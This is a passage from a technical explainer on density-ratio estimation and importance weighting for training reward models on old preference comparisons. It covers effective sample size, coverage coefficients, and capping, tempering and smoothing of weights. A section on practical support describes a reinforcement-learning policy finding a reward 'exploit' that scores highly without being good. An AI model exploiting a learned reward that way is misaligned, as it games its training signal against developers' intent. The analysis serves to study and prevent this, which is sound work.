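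The classifier needs accurate probabilities, not just correct classes, because predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 give ratios of 99 and 999. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a good enough classifier yields usable importance weights once large values are cut off. However, its bound on the number of samples needed to estimate a mean grows with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by 256, though real problems may need far fewer samples. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the other theory assumes the ratio has an upper limit or is already known exactly.

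### Fitting the ratio directly

It is also possible to skip the classifier and fit a function $r(y)$ to the ratio itself, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes as the dominant strategy in research on covariate shift. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) starts from the fact that if $r$ is right, then $r(y)\,q(y)$ equals $p(y)$. It therefore minimizes the KL divergence from $p$ to $r\,q$. Only one term of that divergence depends on $r$, which leaves

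$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log r(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] = 1$$

The first average uses target samples and the second uses source samples, so neither needs a formula for $p$ or $q$. Without the constraint, the method could increase the objective without limit by making $r$ larger everywhere.

Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimizes the squared error between $r$ and the true ratio, averaged over the source. That seems to require the true ratio. But expanding the square gives a cross term in which $q$ multiplies $p/q$, and the product is simply $p$. The objective becomes

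$$\min_r \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]$$

If $r$ is a weighted sum of fixed features, developers can find the minimum by solving one system of linear equations. Relative uLSIF averages the squared term over a mixture of source and target, which keeps the fitted ratio below a fixed limit.

In the earlier example, the SFT model wrote 80% brief and 20% long responses, and the current policy writes 30% and 70%. KLIEP maximizes $0.3\log r_b + 0.7\log r_l$ subject to $0.8\,r_b + 0.2\,r_l = 1$. The solution is the true ratios, 0.375 for brief responses and 3.5 for long ones. uLSIF gives the same two numbers, while relative uLSIF with a mixture of nine parts source to one part target gives 0.4 and 2.8. KLIEP and uLSIF give different estimates when $r$ can't match the true ratio everywhere, because they penalize errors differently. *Direct Density Ratio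 Optimization* (2025) groups such objectives under Bregman divergences and uses the classifier's logistic loss because it is simple.

### When the two sets barely overlap

These estimates fail when the source and target are too easy to tell apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem and find that it typically occurs when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats.

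A classifier that separates old and new responses perfectly might give one stored response a one-in-a-million chance of being new and another a one-in-a-billion chance, so the first gets a thousand times the weight. But raising the second probability to one in a million would add only about a millionth to the classifier's loss. The data therefore barely constrain the difference in weight, even though it determines which comparisons dominate the reward model's training.

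Rhodes and colleagues showed that too little data can cause the problem by itself. They trained a classifier with a single parameter to distinguish samples from a very narrow normal distribution and a broad one. The classifier could represent the true ratio exactly, and they chose the parameter by grid search, so neither the model nor the optimizer could explain the error. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the true one, and each further reduction of the same size in the error required multiplying the number of samples.

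Trained policies can easily cross this gap. Wolf and colleagues' policies moved more than 200 nats from the SFT model in a single round. The problem is worse for pairs, because the divergence between pairs of independent responses is twice the divergence between single responses. A classifier usually works on single responses from a policy 12 nats from the SFT model, but for pairs the divergence is 24 nats.

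Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to build intermediate distributions, which they call waymarks, and estimate the ratio between each one and the next:

$$\frac{p_0(y)}{p_m(y)} = \frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}\cdot\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(y)}{p_m(y)}$$

When the ratios are multiplied, everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. A ratio of $e^{30}$ might become six ratios of around $e^{5}$, and estimating each one is a harder classification task with a more informative loss. On the problem with two normal distributions, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. One worry is that each classifier trains only on its two neighboring sets but is then applied to every example. This caused no visible trouble in the experiments, although the researchers say it needs more study.

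Waymarks are hard to make for text. With continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues blended a sample from each of the two distributions. With discrete data, they took some positions from one sample and the rest from the other, which worked on grids of handwritten characters. But joining the first half of one answer to the second half of another would produce nonsense that a classifier could easily spot. Saved versions of the policy from different points in training would make more natural waymarks.

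If the stored responses came from an unknown model, the developer could use the SFT model as the only waymark:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

The developer can calculate the first factor and only has to estimate the second, which stays the same however much the policy changes. This split helps only if the SFT model's text is somewhat like the unknown source's.

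### A coarse ratio for text

Another way to avoid the chasm is to estimate the ratio on a few simple features of the text. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* to choose training text for language models. They started with the Pile, a huge raw collection, and a small sample of the kind of text they wanted, such as computer science papers.

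Their method, DSIR, lists the single words and adjacent word pairs in each document. "Alice is eating" gives three words and two pairs. A hash function assigns each of these items to one of 10,000 buckets, and unrelated items sometimes share one. DSIR then counts how often each bucket occurs in the target sample and in the raw collection. For each item in a document, it divides the bucket's target frequency by its raw frequency, and it multiplies these ratios to get the document's weight. If a word makes up 0.2% of the target's items and 0.1% of the raw collection's, each use of it doubles the weight. DSIR draws documents without replacement, with probabilities based on these weights. It selected 100 million documents from the full Pile in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

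Xie and colleagues continued training a language model on the selected text and tested it on eight classification datasets. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.76, compared with 82.58 for randomly chosen text and 83.46 for expert-selected text. Replacing the counts with classifiers gave scores of 83.15 and 83.19. This suggests that a crude count can match or beat a classifier, though the gap is small compared with the variation between repeated runs on several datasets.

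DSIR's weights depend on document length, which would be a greater problem with preference data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) explains that the log-ratios are negative on average over source text, so a typical document's weight shrinks as it gets longer and the selection favors short documents. Averaging the log-ratios instead of summing them reduces this effect. Xie and colleagues' main comparison used texts of equal length, but responses vary in length, and policies often start producing longer or shorter ones during training. An exact ratio also falls with length for typical old responses, but that fall reflects the real probabilities. DSIR treats every item as independent evidence, so ten uses of the word in the example multiply the weight by 1,024, even if any document that uses it once is likely to use it ten times.

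### Exact or estimated?

The exact ratio changes with every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with quality. If a policy goes from opening 1% of its answers with "Certainly" to opening 90% that way, the stored answers with that opening get 90 times the weight they would otherwise have. A feature-level ratio avoids this if its features don't register the opening. For features $h(y)$ with value $z$, the feature-level ratio is the average of the exact ratios:

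$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \,\Big|\, h(y)=z\right]$$

Averaging within groups can't increase the variance, so feature-level weights are never more uneven than exact ones, at least before estimation error.

Suppose 10% of the SFT model's responses are long with bullet points and 10% are long without them, while for the current policy these shares are 63% and 7%. The exact density ratios are 6.3 and 0.7, but a ratio based on length alone is 3.5 for both. If the reward model is equally accurate on both kinds of response, the length-based weights produce the same average loss with less variance. If it overrates bullet points, those weights correct only part of the shift. Weights based on word counts can similarly fail to correct for an increase in false claims, because a policy can make false claims with the same vocabulary as true ones.

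The exact ratio is the natural choice when the developer generated the comparisons and kept the model and sampling settings. Estimates are mainly useful for data from closed models or people. Little evidence exists on how well estimates work in this setting, and no published experiment appears to have trained reward models on the same comparisons with both exact and estimated ratios. Ackermann and colleagues used only exact ratios. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* estimates a ratio from preference data, but the ratio is between preferred and rejected responses and is used to train the policy. The closest example of an estimated ratio in reward modeling comes from advertising, where *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) estimated it with a classifier because the original probabilities were never logged.

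## How much can a fixed set of comparisons say about a policy that has moved?

Even if a developer knows the exact density ratio, the old comparisons describe the current policy well only while it stays close to the data-generating policy. As the two policies diverge, a few comparisons receive most of the weight, and eventually the dataset lacks the comparisons that matter most.

### Why the weights become uneven

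The density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so small changes compound. Suppose the data-generating policy chooses between two equally likely tokens, A and B, at each step, while the current policy picks A 55% of the time. Each A then multiplies the ratio by 1.1, and each B by 0.9. A typical old response of 200 tokens has 100 As, which gives it a ratio of 0.37. About 3 in 1,000 old responses have at least 120 As, and their ratios are 20 or more. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two responses' ratios, so a pair of these rare responses has a weight above 400.

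This change is hard to see at any single step because it adds only 0.005 nats of KL divergence per token, or 1 nat over the whole response. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which studies the same weights in policy training, calls the problem the "curse of the horizon". *VESPO* (2026) notes that the log-probability gradient in policy training is a sum over tokens, while the weight that multiplies it is a product.

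### Effective sample size

The usual measure of unevenness is the *effective sample size* (ESS), which *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces to a 1992 technical report by Kong. For weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) always lies between 1, when a single example has all the weight, and $n$, when all the weights are equal (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*). In the earlier example of brief and long responses, 64 of the 100 old comparisons have a weight of 0.14, 32 have a weight of 1.31 and 4 have a weight of 12.25, so the ESS is about 15.

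For a large dataset, the ESS is approximately $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, where the average is over the old data. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on this quantity from the KL divergence alone. The logarithm of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is another measure of distance, the Rényi divergence of order 2, and it is never smaller than the KL divergence $D$. Therefore

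$$\text{ESS} \le n\,e^{-D}$$

Ma and colleagues used this result to justify reducing the priority of stored training examples exponentially as they age. Without that decay, replaying high-priority examples consistently made their language models worse.

If the current policy is $K$ nats from the data-generating policy per response, it is $2K$ nats away per pair. The limit for comparisons is therefore $n\,e^{-2K}$ for any distribution of the weights.

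The ESS is only a rough guide to accuracy. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* shows that the usual formula rests on assumptions that fail even in toy examples. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) adds that the formula does not account for the quantity being averaged. For instance, if a reward model has the same loss on every kind of comparison, normalized weights can give the right average loss even when they are very uneven.

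### The log-normal case

Estimating the ESS itself, rather than just its upper limit, requires the whole distribution of weights. A convenient approximation is that the log of a response's ratio is normally distributed, which is reasonable if the log ratio is the sum of many small, nearly independent token contributions.

Let the variance of this logarithm be $s^2$. The ratios must average 1 over the old responses, which forces the mean of the logarithm to be $-s^2/2$. Over the current policy's responses, the variance is the same and the mean is $+s^2/2$. That second mean is the KL divergence by definition, so $s^2 = 2K$. The log-weight of a pair adds two independent logarithms and has a variance of $4K$. For a log-normal weight with a mean of 1, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is the exponential of that variance, so

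$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} \approx e^{-4K}$$

The table applies the approximation and the general limit to the 278,496 pairs in the dataset of Ackermann and colleagues.

| KL divergence per response | ESS if weights are log-normal | Largest possible ESS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 5,100 | 37,700 |
| 2 nats | 93 | 5,100 |
| 3 nats | 1.7 | 690 |

In the log-normal case, fewer than two effective pairs remain by 3 nats. The two-token example above isn't exactly log-normal, but an exact calculation for it gives about 5,200 effective pairs at 1 nat, almost the same as the log-normal result.

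The log-normal approximation fails when the policy makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. In the earlier example, the share of answers that open with "Certainly" rises from 1% to 90%, which gives a KL divergence of 3.8 nats if nothing else changes. The approximation gives an ESS far below 1, but the correct value is 42.

Differences between prompts have the opposite effect. Published KL divergences are usually averages over prompts, which can hide large movements on some of them. If the policy hasn't changed on half the prompts and has moved 2 nats on the others, the average is 1 nat, but the log-normal ESS is about 190, not the 5,100 it would be if every prompt had moved 1 nat.

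### How many comparisons are enough?

The ESS can also exaggerate the problem, because squaring the weights emphasizes heavy examples that are too rare to contribute much to the average. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples to bring the weighted average close to the true one, provided that the log-weights of examples from the target distribution cluster around their mean. The weighted average is accurate with many more samples than this, but can be badly wrong with many fewer.

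In one of their examples, the data come from 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the theorem gives a sample size of around 3,700. A calculation based on the variance would give 2.8 million. The smaller figure is only a rough estimate, because the theorem leaves a margin in the exponent about as large as the standard deviation of the log-weights, which here is 3.9, or a factor of nearly 50 in either direction.

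The required number of comparisons is about $e^{2K}$, so 278,496 pairs would be enough up to roughly 6 nats per response, rather than the 3 nats that the log-normal ESS implies. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this rough threshold with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The weighted estimate converges if and only if the weight of an example drawn from the target distribution becomes negligible compared with $n$.

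This condition suggests checking what share of the current policy's pairs would have a weight above $n$, which is more informative than the ESS. On average, the old dataset contains fewer than one pair from that whole group. In the log-normal case with 278,496 pairs, the share is 0.1% at 2 nats and 3% at 3 nats, so the data still represent most of what the policy writes. The share rises to 29% at 5 nats and 88% at 10.

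Preference training usually moves the policy much further than that. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens, and their DPO policies ended 45 or 69 nats from the reference model, depending on model size. Ackermann and colleagues plot their reinforcement learning runs over a range of up to 80 nats. Even at 27 nats, $e^{2K}$ is about $3\times10^{23}$ comparisons.

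Reweighting may still help at these distances, because a reward model could benefit from putting more weight on the more relevant comparisons, even if the weights are rough. But the weighted loss is no longer a usable estimate of the loss on the current policy's responses.

### Formal and practical support

Language models ordinarily give every response some probability because they end in a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. This *formal support* guarantees that every weight is defined. *Practical support* is stronger and requires the relevant responses to appear in the dataset.

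Suppose the data-generating policy produces a certain exploit, a kind of response that earns a high learned score without being good, once in a hundred million responses. A dataset of 278,496 pairs contains 556,992 responses, so the chance that it includes the exploit is about 0.6%. Beh and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that an estimate can't be reliable unless the expected number of relevant samples grows without limit. If that number is $c$, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-c}$. A developer would need about 150 million pairs for a 95% chance of including this exploit.

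Even if reinforcement learning finds the exploit and the policy uses it half the time, the fixed set of comparisons contains no example of it to upweight. Capping the weights and the other methods for reducing variance can't add one.

The ESS does not detect the problem in this case. If the policy's other responses keep their old proportions, each becomes half as probable, so every pair in the dataset has a weight of 0.25. Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 278,496, its highest possible value, even though three quarters of the policy's pairs now contain an exploit that no labeler has seen. If the dataset did contain one pair with the exploit, that pair would have a weight of 25 million and make up 99.7% of the total weight.

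Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a related check, the variance estimated from the sample, can indicate convergence much too early. The ESS computed from stored weights can be misleading for a similar reason. In the log-normal case at 3 nats, it would typically be about 100 instead of 1.7, because the pairs with the most extreme weights are missing from the sample.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest treating the sample as large enough when the largest weight's expected share of the total is below a threshold such as 1%. In the log-normal case at 3 nats, that share would typically be about 7%, so the sample would correctly fail the check. The check would miss the absent exploit, though, and Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample themselves. Averaging the weights is simpler and does catch the problem, since exact weights should average about 1 and here they average 0.25. The developer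 has to do this before normalizing the weights, because normalization removes the discrepancy.

A reward model can sometimes score a response that is absent from the comparisons, because it can generalize. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features lie at equal intervals on a line. If the reward is linear in those features, comparing two of the responses determines the score of the third. This generalization comes from the features, and reweighting the comparisons would not add to it.

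### Coverage coefficients

Theorists of offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset, summarize practical support with *coverage coefficients*. These numbers limit how much a reward model's error can grow when the responses come from a new policy. Let $e(y)$ be the error on a response and $w(y)$ its density ratio. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

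The first step uses the importance-weighting identity and the second uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The first factor under the root is a coverage coefficient, which Barla and colleagues call the single-policy concentrability coefficient, $C^\star$. The second factor is the mean squared error on the old responses. For single responses, the coverage coefficient is also $n$ divided by the ESS, so a low ESS and poor coverage are the same problem in this sense.

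Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of response by 5 points and scores all others correctly. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 old responses, the mean squared error on the old data is only 0.0025. A policy that writes only that kind of response has a coefficient of 10,000, so the formula gives a maximum average error of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0025} = 5$, which equals the actual error.

This is how a reward model can do well in training and still lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Ackermann and colleagues cite, shows more generally that a small training error is compatible with large regret under distribution shift. Regret is the true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy.

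Song and colleagues use a stricter coefficient $C$, the largest density ratio of any response under any policy in the class they consider. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the old data. The proof compares a response from the best policy with one from the trained policy. Each contributes a factor of $C$ inside a square root, just as a pair weight contains a ratio for each response.

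They also show that without such coverage, DPO can shift probability to responses nobody has evaluated. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference model only generates the first two. DPO learns their rewards almost correctly but slightly too low, so their probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to the third response. With a reward error of 0.01 and a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, the third response gets almost 10% of the probability. A real reference model would give that response a tiny probability instead of zero, so the KL divergence would be large but not infinite.

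RLHF with a separate reward model needs less coverage. If the learned reward always stays between $-R$ and $R$, the KL penalty keeps the best policy under that reward within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference model, and the dataset only has to cover policies within that distance. This can still be demanding, since the limit is 40 nats when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Song and colleagues also warn that a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a huge density ratio. A policy less than 1 nat away can produce a particular response 10% of the time even if the reference model produces it about once in 220,000 responses.

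### When coverage fails

New comparisons can add the missing responses to the dataset. In the example above, the policy used the exploit in half its responses, so ten pairs from the current policy would almost certainly include it. Labelers would still have to recognize it as bad.

The old comparisons remain informative only under a tight KL limit. Under the log-normal approximation, a developer with 278,496 pairs who wants an ESS of at least 1,000 has to stay within about 1.4 nats. Moving in several small steps doesn't extend this distance, because the weights are still ratios between the current policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the data.

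A looser limit may also help, even if it doesn't make exact weighting feasible. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh, unlabeled responses from the policy. In their smaller model, this reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 nats and raised the win rate against reference summaries from 42.2% to 46.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the larger model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

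The third remedy is pessimism, which means treating a response as worse when the data contain little information about it. A pessimistic method only needs the data to cover one good policy, while ordinary DPO needs coverage of every policy it might choose. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their ensemble method, with a data requirement proportional to $C^\star$. The requirement also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect.

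Their experiments are more encouraging. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while the ensemble's rose and leveled off if it had enough members. With Mistral-7B, the ensemble's best win rate was 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4% for two other pessimistic methods. But pessimism also penalizes good responses that are unlike anything in the dataset.

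## What do capping, tempering and normalizing the weights do?

When the current policy has moved far from the one that generated the data, a few comparisons get such large exact weights that they determine the fit, so developers usually alter the weights before training. This reduces variance, the error that comes from which comparisons happen to be in the dataset, but adds bias, an error that more comparisons would not remove. The altered weights are usually the exact weights for a different distribution, often one between those of the data-generating policy and the current policy, so training fits the reward model to that distribution instead of the current policy's.

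Suppose a dataset has five pairs with log weights of 6, 2, 0, −2 and −6. The raw weights are about 403, 7.4, 1, 0.14 and 0.002. The table shows each pair's share of the total weight before and after three of the alterations explained below.

| Alteration | Log weight 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.0006% | 1.04 |
| Cap of 10 | 54% | 40% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 2.2 |
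| Power of 0.25 | 56% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 3% | 2.6 |
| Relative weights, 10% target share | 63% | 29% | 6% | 1% | 0.02% | 2.0 |

### Capping

Capping replaces every weight above a maximum $c$ by that maximum:

$$w_{\text{cap}} = \min(w, c)$$

A cap of 10 reduces the first pair's weight from 55 times the second's to 1.35 times. The relative weights of the other four pairs don't change.

Multiplying the capped weight by the source probability $q$ gives $\min(p, cq)$. Capping therefore trains on the target distribution $p$, except that no pair can be more than $c$ times as probable as it was in the source (before rescaling to sum to 1). The cap removes probability from the responses the policy has most recently learned to favor. In the earlier example of brief and long responses, 49% of the current policy's pairs have two long responses. Capping their weight of 12.25 at 5 reduces this share to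 28% and raises the effective sample size of 100 comparisons from 15 to 32.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows why a lower maximum helps. Let $W$ be the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss and $n$ the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted reward model's loss on the target distribution exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

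$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how flexible the reward model is. For 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term is about $0.005\,WC$. Once $W$ passes about 194, the second term alone is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A cap of 10 reduces the term to about $0.05\,C$, but the bound then applies to the capped distribution and leaves out the bias.

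The bias from a fixed cap remains however large the dataset grows. A rule that Ionides proposed in 2008 avoids this by capping each weight at $\sqrt{n}$ times the average weight, where $n$ is the number of pairs. For 278,496 pairs, the cap is 528 times the average.

### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides each weight by the total:

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Many implementations also multiply by the number of examples, so that the weights average 1. Normalizing over a whole dataset changes the scale of the loss but not the relative weights, so the first pair still has 98% of the total and the effective sample size is still 1.04. It also makes the estimated average loss slightly biased, because the denominator is random, but this bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

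The order of capping and normalization matters, and a fixed cap can fail in either order. If a developer first scales the five weights to average 1, the largest becomes 4.9 and a cap of 10 has no effect. Capping first fails when the policy is distant. Under the log-normal approximation at 40 nats per response, the median log weight is −80, and the largest among 278,496 pairs would be around −22. Every raw weight is then far below 1, so a cap of 10 never applies, even though a few pairs still dominate the total. Setting the cap as a multiple of the average weight, as Ionides's rule does, avoids both problems.

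Normalizing within each minibatch changes the relative weights across the dataset. Suppose the first two pairs form one batch and the other three form another. The third pair has 0.2% of the weight in the whole dataset but 88% in its own batch, so it gets about 44% of the total influence if both batches count equally. With one pair per batch, every weight becomes 1, so the correction disappears.

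### Tempering

Tempering raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full correction, and a power of 0 weights all pairs equally. The distribution it trains on is proportional to

$$q\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\eta} = p^{\eta}\,q^{1-\eta}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the target and the source, which *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) calls a geometric bridge. TETPO is a policy-training method that, for each group of responses to a prompt, uses the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a set fraction of the group size. If the fraction were one half, the power for the five pairs would be about 0.26.

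When the shift is small, raising the weights to a moderate power can work better than either full correction or no correction. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, tested tempering in policy training on sequences of six tokens from a four-token vocabulary, which is small enough to calculate every error exactly. The KL divergence between the old and new policies was about 0.33 nats. Full correction had no bias, but its mean squared error was 2.90, compared with 0.30 with no correction. A power of 0.25 had the lowest error, 0.20. A power of 0.5 was no more accurate than no correction by this measure, but its average gradient was much closer to the true direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.20 with no correction.

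Policies trained on preferences move much further than 0.33 nats. Under the log-normal approximation, a policy $K$ nats from the data-generating policy gives log weights for pairs with a variance of $4K$. Tempering multiplies this variance by $\eta^2$, so

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} \approx e^{-4\eta^2 K}$$

The tempered weights then target a distribution only $\eta^2 K$ nats per response from the source. The table applies both formulas at 40 nats. Its third column compares a pair whose log weight is one standard deviation above the median with the median pair.

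| Power | Effective fraction of the data | Weight relative to the median pair | Distance of the tempered target from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 3.5 | 0.4 nats |
| 0.03 | 87% | 1.46 | 0.036 nats |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.13 | 0.004 nats |
| 0.001 | 99.98% | 1.013 | 0.00004 nats |

A power small enough to be stable may therefore leave almost no correction. Ackermann and colleagues used a power of 0.001 for language models. At that power, the heaviest of 278,496 pairs would count only about 12% more than the lightest.

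The two formulas also show that tempering can't extend the distance from the source that the data support. If a developer chooses the power to reach an effective fraction $\kappa$, the tempered target is $\tfrac14\ln(1/\kappa)$ nats from the source, however far the policy has moved. That distance is 0.17 nats when $\kappa$ is one half. For 1,000 effective pairs out of 278,496, it is 1.4 nats, the same limit as for exact weights.

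Tempering can also shift weight away from the prompts where the policy has changed most, even though the developer wanted more weight on the responses that have changed. For each prompt, exact weights average 1 over the possible pairs, but tempered weights average less than 1 if the policy has changed. In the log-normal case, the average is $e^{-2\eta(1-\eta)K}$. With a power of 0.1, a prompt on which the policy has moved 40 nats gets less than a thousandth of the weight of a prompt on which it hasn't moved. With a power of 0.001, it gets 8% less, which is still more than the typical 1.3% difference between pairs for the same prompt. Correcting this requires an estimate of each prompt's average weight, which is hard to get from one pair per prompt.

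### Relative weights

A relative weight compares the target with a mixture of source and target. If the target's share of the mixture is $a$, the weight is

$$w_{\text{rel}} = \frac{p}{(1-a)\,q + a\,p} = \frac{w}{(1-a) + a\,w}$$

A relative weight can never exceed $1/a$. With a 10% share ($a = 0.1$), the weight of 403 becomes 9.8 and the weight of 7.4 becomes 4.5, while small weights rise by about a ninth. Relative weights act like a gradual cap, so they also reduce the weight of 7.4, which a cap of 10 leaves unchanged.

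The weighted training distribution is proportional to a weighted harmonic mean of $p$ and $q$. Where the policy gives pairs much higher probability than the source does, this mean is close to $q/a$, so the pairs stay in nearly the source's proportions. Where the policy gives them much lower probability, the mean is close to $p/(1-a)$, so the correction is nearly complete.

Normalizing within a minibatch has a similar effect. Suppose a batch has $B$ pairs, and the weights of all but one add up to their expected total of $B-1$. If the remaining pair has weight $w$, its normalized weight multiplied by $B$ is $Bw/(B-1+w)$, which equals the relative weight with a target share of $1/B$. Normalizing in batches of 10 therefore limits this rescaled weight to 10, whether or not the developer intended a limit. When the weights are very uneven, the other weights usually add up to much less than $B-1$,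 which increases the distortion.

Developers can combine tempering with relative weights, but using both may add little over using one. When weights are already close to 1, using relative weights with a 10% target share has about the same effect as raising the weights to a further power of 0.9.

### Length normalization

Length normalization replaces the product of a response's $T$ token ratios by their geometric mean, to stop the ratio from becoming more extreme as responses get longer:

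$$\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

If every response in the five pairs has 100 tokens, the log weights shrink to 0.06, 0.02, 0, −0.02 and −0.06. The weights range from 0.94 to 1.06, and the effective sample size is 4.99. For responses of equal length, this is the same as tempering with a power of $1/T$.

When lengths differ, length normalization raises each response's weight to a different power, which can reverse a correction. Suppose one response has 400 tokens and a log ratio of 8, and the other has 40 tokens and a log ratio of −2. The exact log weight of the pair is 6, the same as the first pair in the example. The length-normalized log weight is $8/400 - 2/40 = -0.03$, so a pair that should count 403 times as much as average now counts slightly less than average. The effective distribution stays closer to the source for long responses than for short ones, so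 no single power describes where it lies between the two policies.

In policy training, *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean to prevent gradient spikes that depend on length. The paper compares its method with GSPO, which takes the geometric mean over a whole response and limits it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. Over 9,000 tokens, about the length of the responses in the paper's experiments, the upper limit still allows a full ratio of about 37.

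In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared the geometric mean with separate token ratios and with no weights. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and kept the rest of the update the same. Token ratios gave the highest accuracy on new problems, and accuracy declined substantially with both alternatives. Reward model training can't use this token-level weighting, because labelers judge whole responses.

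### Pareto smoothing

Pareto smoothing replaces only the largest weights, using the shape of the upper tail instead of a fixed maximum. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) introduced the method, which starts from Ionides's capping rule. As *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes it, the procedure takes the $M$ largest of $S$ weights, where $M$ is the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt{S}$. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them, a standard model for extreme values with a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $k$. It then replaces the $M$ weights, in order of size, by values that the fitted distribution would typically produce:

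$$a + \frac{\sigma}{k}\left[(1-z_j)^{-k} - 1\right], \qquad z_j = \frac{j-\tfrac12}{M}$$

Here $a$ is the threshold where the tail begins and $j$ runs from 1 to $M$. Finally, the procedure caps every weight at the largest raw weight.

For 278,496 pairs, $M$ is about 1,583. Suppose the threshold is 10, the scale is 5, the shape is 0.5, and the two largest raw weights are 4,000 and 300. Smoothing would replace those weights with 563 and 325. Five pairs are too few for this method, because $M$ would be 1 and nobody can fit a tail to a single weight. The effective distribution has no simple formula. Pairs with weights below the threshold keep the exact correction, and pairs above it get weights that depend on their rank.

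The estimated shape also indicates whether the weights are usable. *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022) gives the usual guidelines, under which a shape below 0.5 indicates good performance and smoothed weights are reliable up to about 0.7 but unreliable beyond that. Under the log-normal approximation with 278,496 pairs, the shape would pass 0.7 between 1 and 2 nats per response and would be around 4 at 40 nats. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) points out that smoothing can't make up for a source that is too far from the target, so for reward models smoothing is probably more useful as a test than as a remedy.

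### Minibatches, learning rates and gradient clipping

Neural networks learn from small batches, so uneven weights also affect the course of training by making gradients noisier. *Stable Asynchrony* explains that a weighted gradient is about as noisy as an unweighted gradient from a batch whose size equals the effective sample size. If the effective sample size is 20% of the batch, 64 weighted pairs are about as informative as 13 unweighted ones.

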